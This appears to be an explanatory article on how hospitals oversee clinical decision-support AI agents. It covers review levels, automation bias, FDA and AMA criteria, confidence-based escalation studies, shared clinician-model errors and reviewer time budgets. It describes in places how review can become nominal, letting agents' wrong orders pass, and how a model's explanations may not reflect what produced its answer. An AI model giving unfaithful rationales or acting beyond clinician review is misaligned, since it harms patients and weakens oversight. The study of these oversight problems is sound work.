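# Human oversight of clinical decision-support agents: review under workload, escalation and audit records

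## What these agents do and what their reviewers are asked to do

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Much of it works inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which staff document and order a patient's care. A clinical decision-support agent also plans several steps, retrieves data and uses tools, and it may draft orders or messages for a clinician to approve. It is usually built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and write prose.

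An agent might help treat a patient with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The usual preventive treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting and so makes bleeding more likely. The agent collects the patient's age, kidney function, other drugs and past bleeds from the record. It retrieves the current guideline, recommends a drug and dose, and fills in the order form. The order remains a draft until a clinician accepts, changes or rejects it. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes much the same case up to the recommendation. It presents the case as an illustration and does not claim that anyone has validated such a system from end to end.

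A sign-off is the clinician's recorded approval of a recommendation. A decision to reject or change the recommendation is an override, whether or not the clinician turns out to be right. A sign-off shows that someone approved the order but not how closely they looked at it, and much of the trouble with clinical oversight comes from treating sign-offs as evidence of close review.

### Alerts, scores, recommendations and agents

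The same patient could meet four rather different kinds of software, and each leaves the clinician with a different job.

A rule-based alert follows fixed if-then rules that experts wrote in advance. It has no memory and does not learn. For example, if a doctor orders an anti-inflammatory painkiller for a patient who takes an anticoagulant, a warning opens. The doctor can check the warning in seconds because both drugs are on the screen and the rule is familiar.

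A risk score condenses many facts into one number. The common stroke scores for atrial fibrillation add up points for age, hypertension, diabetes and so on, and a clinician can redo the sum. Newer scores come from machine-learning models that combine notes, images and laboratory results in ways a clinician can't recalculate by hand. Both kinds of score provide only an estimate, and the clinician decides what to do about it.

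A language-model recommendation is advice in prose, often with reasons. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers test medical language models, puts such recommendations at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 3. In its examples, a level 0 system explains what an MRI scan is, a level 1 system extracts the medication list from a discharge note, and a level 2 system advises whether an MRI is appropriate for a particular patient. A level 2 system cannot call other software or change the record, so the clinician has to turn the advice into an order by hand.

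Level 3, "agents under human supervision", covers software that assembles the earlier results, drafts the order and queues it for sign-off. This removes the retyping but gives the reviewer more to check. The agent has chosen which parts of the record to read, which guideline to fetch and which values to enter, and a mistake in any of these choices can end up in an order that looks finished. Ye and colleagues report that agents often mishandle the linked data formats of health records, so that a sound plan ends in a malformed command. Many of these commands fail visibly. Others are more dangerous because they go through with a wrong value, such as an incorrect dose below a sensible rationale, and a reviewer who reads only the rationale will approve the order. The rationale may also mislead, since the survey cites studies in which a model's explanation was plausible but did not reflect what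 had produced the answer.

The reviewer of an agent needs to see more than its advice. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a qualitative study, lists four other things the reviewer needs: the system's current state, the actions it has already taken, the steps it intends to take next, and the conditions under which someone should step in or shut it down.

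### Review before action, supervision, and action without review

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a US professional body, sorts human involvement into three arrangements in its infographic *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*. With a human in the loop, a person reviews the output and approves or changes it before anything happens. With a human on the loop, the software acts by itself while a person supervises and intervenes if necessary. With the human out of the loop, the software decides and acts and no one reviews the individual case.

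For the patient with atrial fibrillation, this determines whether the order waits for the doctor, goes to the pharmacy while the doctor can still cancel it, or goes ahead without the doctor.

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines the middle arrangement as one in which the software starts actions without prior review, staff receive cases that meet preset criteria for uncertainty, and staff check selected other actions soon after they start. A check shortly afterwards is soon enough for a repeat blood test, but it may well be too late for an anticoagulant that a nurse gives within the hour, leaving staff little practical power to intervene. The paper also describes silent deployment, in which the software runs on current patients but its outputs go only into a log, so that, before anyone relies on the outputs, a hospital can compare them with what happened.

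At Level 3 in the autonomy survey, agents may prepare orders, referrals and messages, but nothing takes effect until a clinician has independently reviewed it. Ye and colleagues also anticipate systems that carry out low-risk steps by themselves once a policy has approved that type of step. The word "agent" is therefore a poor guide to which arrangement a hospital has. The EHR permissions are a better guide because they determine whether the agent's account can only save drafts or can also send them. Anyone judging a deployment would do well to check these permissions before reading the vendor's description.

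AMIA's second document on the subject, *Proposed Policy Positions*, is a draft that AMIA's *Policy Summit Pre-Reads* put forward for members to work on at a 2026 meeting in Washington. It names four loops in which people oversee a tool. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help shape the tool. In the governance loop, an institution decides what to deploy, where, and on what evidence. In the clinical loop, clinicians accept or override the tool's output at the bedside. The learning loop covers monitoring and updates after launch. Sign-off happens only in the clinical loop, where a doctor with one patient and one draft can hardly tell whether the tool has become less accurate over time. AMIA concludes that having a clinician check the output is not enough, because the clinician can see so little.

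### How attention fails

Cognitive load is the demand a task places on a person's limited attention and working memory. A doctor who receives advice on an anticoagulant as a paragraph of text has to hold the drug, the dose, the kidney result and the interacting medicines in mind while filling in an order form. Ye and colleagues say this adds to workload and is a source of transcription errors, and they present agents as a way to reduce that workload. It is less clear whether agents do so, because checking a finished order against a long record can be harder than writing a short order. AMIA's *Human Judgment in the Age of Clinical AI*, which announces a policy forum, asks where AI removes human work and where it shifts that work to a new supervisory layer.

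Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less to alerts after seeing many that are irrelevant or wrong. Dinc and Ardic imagine an agent that monitors patients on warfarin, an older anticoagulant whose effect staff track with a regular blood test, the international normalized ratio. If the agent reports every slightly high or low value, staff learn to dismiss the messages, and the alert for a dangerous value looks the same as the forty harmless ones before it. Raising the threshold reduces the number of harmless alerts but risks missing a critical change. Dinc and Ardic list both alert fatigue and missed critical changes as dangers.

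Automation bias is over-reliance on automated advice. It can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or to miss what the system did not flag. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the tool is wrong and the doctor defers to it, the patient undergoes unnecessary and possibly harmful care. As a made-up example of the second problem, suppose another clinic has put the patient with atrial fibrillation on an interacting antibiotic, and the only record is a scanned letter that the agent did not read. The agent's draft lists no interactions, so the doctor, who would once have asked about new medicines, signs it without asking.

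The thyroid case also shows that overriding a flag is harder and riskier for the reviewer than accepting it. Accepting it takes little explanation. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and facing liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool was right. This difference can push even diligent, sceptical doctors towards accepting the flag.

Clinicians also err by relying too little on AI advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who frequently dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impression, so neither a high nor a low override rate proves that oversight is good. Trials discussed later measured the harm from over-reliance by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

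### Conditions for meaningful review

Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to detect a wrong recommendation and change what happens. Recent papers closely agree on these conditions. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, name knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. *From model failure to system harm* lists nearly the same four in more abstract terms, with "cognitive space" in place of time. That change is useful because a reviewer at the end of a night shift can do less with ten free minutes than a rested one. The agreement comes from reasoning about oversight, though, and does not establish how much of each condition is enough.

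For the anticoagulant order, information means that the doctor can open the kidney result, see its date, and read the guideline passage itself as well as the agent's summary of it. Time means that the doctor has long enough to do this for that order and the others in the queue.

To review the tool competently, the doctor must know both anticoagulation and what this particular tool tends to get wrong. AMIA notes that clinicians' years of medical training include no computational training, yet the usual approach expects them to understand an algorithm well enough to overrule it. In its draft, AMIA asks developers to disclose where the training data came from and to state a tool's limits much as a drug label lists contraindications. It also wants people, not only a second AI, to review the system's explanations and documentation.

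Authority and the chance to intervene are easy to confuse. A junior doctor may have a reject button but lack the authority to use it, if rejecting a draft means having to defend the choice to a senior colleague who trusts the tool. If the pharmacy has already dispensed the drug, even a consultant with full authority may have no chance to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds a requirement missing from the shorter lists, that the clinician can carry on safely when the system is unavailable. Otherwise, a clinician who rejects the software's advice has to fall back on a way of working that the department may have let lapse.

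All of these conditions must be met together. Extra time does little for a reviewer who cannot see the source data, and even a well-informed review has no effect if the order has already gone out. A hospital cannot assume that it meets the conditions just because its policy mentions human review. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that an institution has to specify who reviews, when, with what information and with what power to reverse a decision, because a nominal checkpoint can satisfy procedure and leave the algorithm's influence almost unchanged.

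### Is the reviewer a safeguard?

According to Toro-Tobon and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. This form of oversight depends on whether clinicians can do that review.

Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?*, a Viewpoint published in *The Lancet* in June, that human-in-the-loop oversight works more as symbolic reassurance than as protection. They say this is partly because time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints turn review into cursory approval. They also consider a model that presumes constant human availability unrealistic, and possibly a risk in itself, in many low-income and middle-income countries, where each clinician cares for a very large number of patients.

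The rest of the Viewpoint's argument would hold even if every reviewer had ample time, and it seems the stronger half. AI can amplify existing inequities more widely than any single prejudiced doctor could, and oversight built around one neutral reviewer misses some harms to people who face several disadvantages at once. A doctor who approves one order for one patient cannot see that the same agent undertreats a whole group, however carefully that doctor reads. The Viewpoint therefore proposes treating AI as one voice among several in clinical deliberation, giving community-owned governance the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. This is an argument built partly on social theory, and how far review has become symbolic in any given hospital still needs to be measured.

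Price (2026) argues from a legal perspective in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that research increasingly shows clinicians are poorly prepared for this burden, and that the idea of the physician's final responsibility poorly reflects how modern medicine works.

A separate criticism is that reviewers may make results worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points to studies in which AI systems alone outperformed people with access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. If this were also true in patient care, giving reviewers more time and authority would not help much. But the article notes that such tasks do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice, and that many participants had never used an advanced generative system. It calls for studies in live clinical settings.

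Most of organised medicine, by contrast, wants physicians to oversee AI. The World Medical Association (WMA), in its 2025 *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care*, asks for a "physician-in-the-loop", meaning that a licensed physician must review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, before they affect care. The American Medical Association (AMA) also insists on meaningful physician oversight. One reason is that clinicians often know things the record does not contain, such as what the patient fears or which medicines the patient will actually take. AMIA describes contextual judgment under uncertainty as healthcare's primary safety mechanism. Another reason is that a patient who comes to harm needs a person who must answer for the decision. Patients also seem to want oversight. In an international survey that *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*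 cites, 92.3% of patients considered oversight by the endoscopist necessary, although this is evidence of what they expect and not of how well the oversight works.

The two camps are closer on liability than their wording suggests. The WMA places final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment with the physician, but it also wants developers, physicians and healthcare organisations to share legal liability in proportion to their roles. One can also hold a doctor answerable without believing that the doctor will catch the errors. The camps disagree more sharply over the demand that a physician review every output. Even on this point, the preamble to the WMA statement accepts that AI may work independently, under human accountability, in "specific, well-defined tasks", but does not identify those tasks.

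## Deciding which recommendations need a clinician's review

A hospital that follows the WMA literally has a physician review every output. If its agent handles anticoagulant orders, repeat blood tests and appointment letters, the physician spends most of the day on letters and blood tests, and gives the anticoagulant orders the same brief look as everything else. The hospital could instead decide beforehand which recommendations need close examination, which need a quick look, and which staff can check later in samples.

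The hospital should decide separately for each type of recommendation whether a clinician must review it. The same agent produces recommendations as different as "start an anticoagulant" and "repeat the potassium test in a week", so a single decision for the whole agent would be too crude.

### Five questions about each type of recommendation

Whether a recommendation needs a clinician's review depends first on how badly the patient could be harmed if it is wrong and nobody notices. A wrong anticoagulant dose can cause a fatal bleed, while an unnecessary potassium test means a needle prick. Recommendations to do nothing should be judged the same way. If the agent wrongly concludes that a patient needs no anticoagulant, it drafts no order, so a rule that triggers review only when there is an order to sign will miss the error, and the patient may have a stroke.

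The next factor is reversibility, which depends on whether someone would notice the error in time and be able to undo it. A clinic has weeks to cancel a routine referral, but a nurse can't take back a dose the patient has swallowed.

The third question is whether the patient can wait as long as a proper review takes. If not, shortening the review is a poor solution, because a clinician with twenty seconds for a five-minute check will mostly just approve the recommendation. It would be better to follow a protocol that clinicians agreed on beforehand, add staff for those cases, or not use the agent for them.

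The hospital should also consider how well the agent performs on this type of recommendation in similar patients, preferably its own. A vendor's overall accuracy figure is weak evidence about anticoagulant doses in people with failing kidneys. Without better evidence, the hospital should keep full review or run the agent silently first. The Coalition for Health AI, or CHAI (2026), released a testing and evaluation framework for agentic AI in July that may help with this step.

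Finally, the need for a clinician's review depends on whether the agent recommends, drafts or acts. If the agent sends an order on its own, no one reviews it unless the hospital appoints a reviewer.

The severity and reversibility of the harm an error could cause set the starting level of review. Good local evidence can lower that level, except where an error could kill or disable a patient before anyone could step in. A shortage of time never lowers it. If the agent is permitted to act, the level is higher until the agent has a track record on that type of action. For example, a recommendation to start an anticoagulant gets full review, renewal of a long-standing blood pressure tablet might get a brief one, and staff can check just a sample of the recommendations for repeat blood tests. This procedure is good practice, not a legal requirement, although EU law does require human oversight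 of high-risk AI systems.

### The AMA's four steps

On 13 October 2026 the AMA released a nonbinding framework for agentic AI that performs clinical functions. Its central principle is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". In a co-written legal summary for *The National Law Review*, Kallur describes four steps, each with questions for the clinicians who adopt an agent.

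1. Function. Clinicians identify the agent's task, intended use, patients and setting. "Helps with atrial fibrillation" would be too vague. "Drafts first anticoagulant orders for adult outpatients" is specific enough to test.
2. Evidence and risk. They examine performance, safety, clinical benefit, fit with their own population, and uncertainty. The worse the consequences of failure, the more rigorous this examination should be.
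3. Authority and oversight. They define what the agent may do, and what human or institutional oversight it needs in order to do it safely. For the anticoagulant agent, this step would settle its permissions in the EHR.
4. Accountability. They assign responsibility according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A doctor who can't see or change the agent's dosing rules would carry less of it than the people who can.

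The AMA wants frequent reassessment of evidence, risk, authority and oversight. This is the most useful part of its advice for setting review levels, because it makes each level provisional. A hospital that withdraws full review after a good year should restore it if the vendor changes the model or the hospital's patient population changes.

The steps don't give a hospital its thresholds, so two hospitals could follow them faithfully and reach opposite conclusions about the same agent. The steps are also in some tension with policies that the AMA's policy-making body, the House of Delegates, adopted in June, under which AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. If authority grows with evidence, an agent might eventually be allowed to act alone on some task. The June policies suggest that many physicians would not want that, however good the evidence.

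### What the FDA's test settles

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also asks whether a clinician can review a recommendation, but it asks in order to decide whether software is a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, took some decision support out of the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The full text is in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a regulatory consultancy's transcript of the version of 29 January. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

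1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as an electrocardiogram trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result, a discharge summary or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
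4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

In an FDA example close to the anticoagulant case, software that takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from a heart-monitor report and offers a prioritised list of treatments meets the third criterion. An agent that names one drug is less likely to meet it, because the FDA treats a specific treatment output as a directive. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. But more than one anticoagulant is often suitable, so an agent that drafts an order for one of them may well be a device.

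To support independent review, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients, and identify the input data and the quality they need. It also asks for a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and any missing or unexpected inputs. For the anticoagulant, the doctor would see which kidney result the software used, how it matched the patient to the guideline, and whether the patient's weight was missing. The FDA also warns against information overload and asks developers to put the facts most relevant to the decision first.

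Having enough time to review a recommendation does not make up for missing information about how it was produced. The FDA describes a program that suggests follow-up after a routine mammogram report to a clinician who has the right training and is not under time pressure. The program still fails the fourth criterion because the developer has not adequately disclosed the inputs, how separate the training and validation data were, or which variables drove the suggestion.

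Time-critical software fails the same criterion no matter how much it discloses. The FDA reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the advice, and that urgency increases automation bias because people can't weigh other information. In its examples, software that predicts a patient's cardiovascular events from ordinary clinical data can escape enforcement, but the same software predicting an event within 24 hours remains a device. Software that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and raises an alarm also remains a device.

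Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA moved this time test from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach. The agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Prescribing a first anticoagulant probably isn't time-critical in a clinic but might be in an emergency department.

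Meeting the fourth criterion does not show that review works, because the criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to enable. A program can meet it even if every doctor in the hospital clicks "accept" without reading. The FDA says that some developers may need usability testing, but it sets no required error-detection rate for reviewers. Device status does not mean that software is unsafe, only that the FDA has authority over it. If anything, a hospital should look harder at review when software is not a device, because the law excludes such software on the assumption that a clinician can check it.

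### Routing by the agent's confidence

Deciding by type still leaves many individual cases to review. One way to reduce them is to have the agent report its confidence and send only the doubtful cases to a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this in *READY or Not*. Most of them work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers.

Sixteen agent systems were tested on 750 audit questions about past patients, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For each question, the agent searched the record, applied the clinical standard and returned one of four verdicts (yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous), along with its confidence as a percentage. The accept-or-escalate policy accepts any verdict at or above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician.

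The reliability of the combined system is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases the policy accepts without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of escalated cases that end up correct after human review. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half the cases, froze it, and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on R reached the target, which in the main comparison was 76%.

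Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of clinician review. Working alone on the first half of the cases, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a clinician and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was practically unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A hospital that wants to use confidence to decide which cases a clinician reviews therefore has to test the confidence score itself.

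The policy still let many errors through. The published figures imply that it accepted 264 of Sonnet 5's 375 test cases without review, and that about 43 of those were wrong. With a stricter target of 85%, all 16 systems had to send more than 90% of cases to a person. Few hospitals would settle for 85% on drug orders, so this kind of routing would have saved hardly any work there.

No clinician reviewed the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewer accuracy, h, was 90% for all of them. This also limits what the system can achieve, since accuracy on those cases could not exceed 90% however good the agent was. They report how low h could fall before each policy stopped qualifying, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna. The GPT-5.6-Luna policy would therefore fail if fatigue lowered reviewers' accuracy by just over one percentage point. Actual reviewer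 accuracy might also vary with the threshold, because the cases an agent is less certain about may be harder for people too.

Some confidence scores were barely usable. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different values across all its answers, and the only workable threshold sent every case to review. Although the framework allows a separate limit on severe failures, the success measure also counted all wrong verdicts equally, so a missed bleed would count the same as a harmless misreading.

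On this evidence, it is safer to use an agent's confidence scores to add reviews than to remove them. A low score is a good reason to look closely at a routine renewal, but a new anticoagulant order shouldn't skip a doctor's review because its score is high, particularly when the agent lacks a fact that is in a scanned letter it never opened.

### When clinician and model miss the same cases

Sending a case to a clinician helps only if the clinician gets it right when the agent gets it wrong. If both tend to miss the same atypical presentations, the clinician's review adds much less than one would expect from their separate accuracy figures. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure this overlap before they adopt a tool.

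When separate teams write the same program, their versions can fail on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for everyone. The versions are therefore weaker checks on one another than software engineers once hoped. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program through a million tests each, and the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, in breast screening, lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

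The proposed audit compares a clinician's answers with the model's on the same cases. The clinician records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The evaluators run a fixed version of the model on the same information, score both answers against a reference standard, and put each case into one of four groups: both right, only the model wrong, only the clinician wrong, or both wrong.

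In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, an audit of 1,000 cases found that only the clinician was wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. The clinician's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases, or about seven. The audit found 15, about 2.1 times as many.

The model makes 75 errors, and the unaided clinician would also have been wrong on 15 of them, or 20%. So a clinician who errs on fewer than one case in ten overall errs on one in five of the cases where the model is wrong. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the clinician thinks as independently after seeing the model's answer as before.

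High agreement between clinician and agent is poor evidence that either is right, because the clinician's answer can also influence the agent's. Amoei and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis of a randomised trial in which the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of 58 sampled cases when it answered after the clinician. When it answered first, its list contained all of them in only 3%.

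The paper suggests a possible no-go threshold of 1.2 times the shared-error rate expected if errors were independent, with a tighter limit for cases that could cause serious harm. The example fails because even the lower end of its confidence interval (0.9% to 2.5%) is above that threshold. At these error rates, even a pair whose errors really were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could assemble 20,000 cases with an agreed right answer, so in practice they would have to pool data or confine the tool to patients where the overlap in errors looks small. The framework is still conceptual, and its authors know of no published four-way breakdown from a hospital's own cases.

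This idea can help assign review even without a full audit. Where the doctor and the model are likely to make the same errors, a longer review by the same doctor may help little, but a new source of information, such as a repeat test or a call to the patient's pharmacy, may help more. When clinician and model disagree, Amoei and colleagues would send the case to an independent second clinician. They also suggest reviewing cases with warning signs instead of a fixed share of all cases. These signs include unsupported citations, answers that change between runs, and rare or high-acuity presentations, none of which depends on the agent's own confidence rating.

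### Two programmes that reduced human review

The strongest evidence for varying the amount of human review comes from breast screening. In the Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, not for the confidence of its prediction. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

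Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that using AI in breast cancer screening cut the number of readings by radiologists by 44.2%. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group. They recalled slightly more women for further tests in the AI group (2.1%) than in the control group (1.9%).

Those figures could not show what the radiologists and the software had both missed. To assess that, the researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. In *The Lancet* in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the AI-supported method was no worse by the trial's preset margin. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8%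 without it, and specificity was the same in both groups.

This is good evidence for using one reader instead of two on low-risk images, but a radiologist still read every examination, so it does not support removing the reader altogether. It is also hard to apply to an agent that drafts treatment orders, because screening is a single repeated task with a clear outcome two years later, and hardly any drug order has a follow-up that clear.

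Utah went further in January 2026, announcing a pilot in which software from Doctronic, an AI health company, renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes pain medicines, ADHD medicines and injections. The software checks the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the software can renew drugs in that class without a physician reviewing each case.

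Much of this is sensible. A renewal continues a decision that a clinician has already made, the riskiest drugs are excluded, and the software must qualify for permission one class at a time. But 250 reviews is a small sample. Even if they found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 12 in every 1,000 renewals, at 95% confidence. Drugs within a class may also carry rather different risks.

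Doctronic's earlier evidence does not fill that gap. The company had reported that its treatment plans matched those of physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but urgent care is a different task from renewals, and the system and the physicians could have made the same errors. The pilot needs a count of harms that come to light later, as in MASAI, including harms among patients whose renewals no physician saw.

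John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, warned that without physician input the technology poses serious risks to patients and physicians. An AMA (2026) resolution from the association's private-practice section, which cites Doctronic, asks for model legislation under which AI could not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. It also seeks to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". This objection concerns who may hold the authority to prescribe, so more data from Utah would not answer it. A hospital can take the objection seriously and still learn from the pilot's design, above all from its rule that full review starts again for each new class of drug.

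### Three tiers of review

Sampled review after the fact should check patient outcomes as well as paperwork. A separate AMA (2026) resolution, from the organised medical staff section, calls for regular meetings, perhaps weekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations, including delayed consequences. That would be a lot of work where an agent makes many recommendations, but it is a reasonable standard for the first months after a hospital stops reviewing each recommendation individually. The tiers below follow from the five questions, and the examples are illustrative.

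| Tier | Use it for | What the clinician does | When to change the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | Errors that could cause serious or lasting harm before anyone could step in; any type of recommendation without good local evidence. Example: a first anticoagulant order. | Forms a view from the source data before approving, and checks the drug, dose, recent results and what may be missing. Nothing happens until then. | Lower it only for less dangerous types, after enough reviewed cases and follow-up of outcomes. If the patient can't wait for the review, use an agreed protocol or leave the agent out. |
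| Brief review | Moderate harm that staff could notice and correct in time, with good evidence for this type of recommendation. Example: renewing a long-standing blood pressure tablet. | Checks a short list of key facts before approving, such as the latest kidney result and any new medicines. | Raise the case to full review if the agent reports low confidence, data are missing, the presentation is unusual, or clinician and agent disagree. |
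| Sampled review after the fact | Minor, easily reversible harm, with strong local evidence and a way to stop the agent. Example: ordering a repeat routine blood test. | Examines a random sample soon afterwards, plus all complaints and known harms, and includes cases where the agent recommended nothing. | Return the whole type to review before action after a serious error, a new model version or a change in the patients. |

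## Working out how much review clinicians have time for

A hospital can put every type of recommendation in a sensible tier and still ask its clinicians to review more than they have time for. It can check for this with simple arithmetic, shown below for an invented service with illustrative figures.

Eight physicians use an agent that makes 480 recommendations a day, or 60 for each of them. A careful check takes 2 minutes, so each physician needs 120 minutes a day for review but has only 45. A physician who tries to check everything in that time has 45 seconds per recommendation.

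With review tiers, each physician gives 6 recommendations a full review of 4 minutes and 18 a brief review of 1 minute:

(6 × 4) + (18 × 1) = 42 minutes

The other 36 go ahead, and staff review a sample of them later. The plan now fits, with only 3 minutes to spare. If the latest kidney result is hard to find and a full review takes 5 minutes, the total rises to 48 minutes. If brief reviews take 75 seconds, it rises to 46.5 minutes.

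Sampling also takes time. The eight physicians leave 288 recommendations a day for sampling, and checking one in ten at 2 minutes each would take about 58 minutes, or 7 minutes per physician. Each physician's spare 3 minutes would cover only about 4% of the 288 in total. The hospital therefore has to schedule separate time for sampling or give the job to someone else.

If the agent's output rises by 20% and the mix stays the same, the plan no longer fits:

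| Per physician per day | 60 recommendations | 72 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews, 4 minutes each | 6 (24 minutes) | 7.2 (28.8 minutes) |
| Brief reviews, 1 minute each | 18 (18 minutes) | 21.6 (21.6 minutes) |
| Total review before action | 42 minutes | 50.4 minutes |
| Time available | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Left for later sampling | 36 | 43.2 |

The limit comes at a rise of about 7%, or 64 recommendations each, well below 20%. The EHR won't stop at that point, so physicians will probably absorb the extra work by speeding up. If they leave their full reviews unchanged, the brief ones will shrink from 60 seconds to 45. The overrun may also affect patients. *Workload and workflow implications*, a review of decision support in general practice, found studies in which clinicians arranged follow-up appointments to keep consultations from running late.

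Adding a ninth physician would bring each physician's load back to 44.8 minutes. The hospital could also switch off the agent's least useful types of recommendation, but it should not move recommendations to a lower tier just to save time.

### Measuring the demand

A hospital needs its own figures to draw up such a budget. It can count recommendations from the EHR by type and hour for several weeks. The count should be per shift, because half the drafts may arrive in the hour after the morning round, and a daily average would hide this. It should also include revised drafts, since a new laboratory result can change a dose that a doctor has already checked.

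To estimate how many minutes a check takes, someone can time several clinicians as they review past cases. The clinicians need to do the whole check, including opening the kidney result and the guideline passage. A time budget based on how long clinicians take now would be too small if they already rush.

Finding the source data can take much of that time. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* cites an estimate that outpatient clinicians spend nearly 80 minutes a day reviewing charts before appointments. A clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study from 2026, complained of "six clicks to get one answer". In the invented service, an extra 20 seconds of searching in each of the 24 reviews would add 8 minutes a day and exceed the time budget. Linking the draft to the dated result may free more time than a faster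 agent would.

The hospital should count interruptions separately, along with the time clinicians take to resume what they were doing. It should also check that the 45 minutes on the rota are actually free, because otherwise review will take time from other work. Primary care physicians already spend about an hour and a half a day on some 150 inbox messages, according to an estimate in *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, and they continue after clinic hours.

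Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they did. Unlike a log, it captures how hard the work felt, but it is a poor guide to how long the work took or whether the person checked anything. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, 16 of which used NASA-TLX or a version of it. In one of these, a German study of software that helps radiologists read prostate scans, reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes while NASA-TLX scores did not change significantly. Some of the other studies used only three or four of the questions, so their scores are hard to compare. None of the 21 used a validated instrument to measure the burden of verifying AI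 output.

EHR activity logs record time-stamped actions, such as opening a result or signing an order. They cover every shift at little cost and don't depend on memory. However, a log looks the same whether a doctor is thinking or has left the screen open to answer the phone, and it omits whatever happens outside the EHR.

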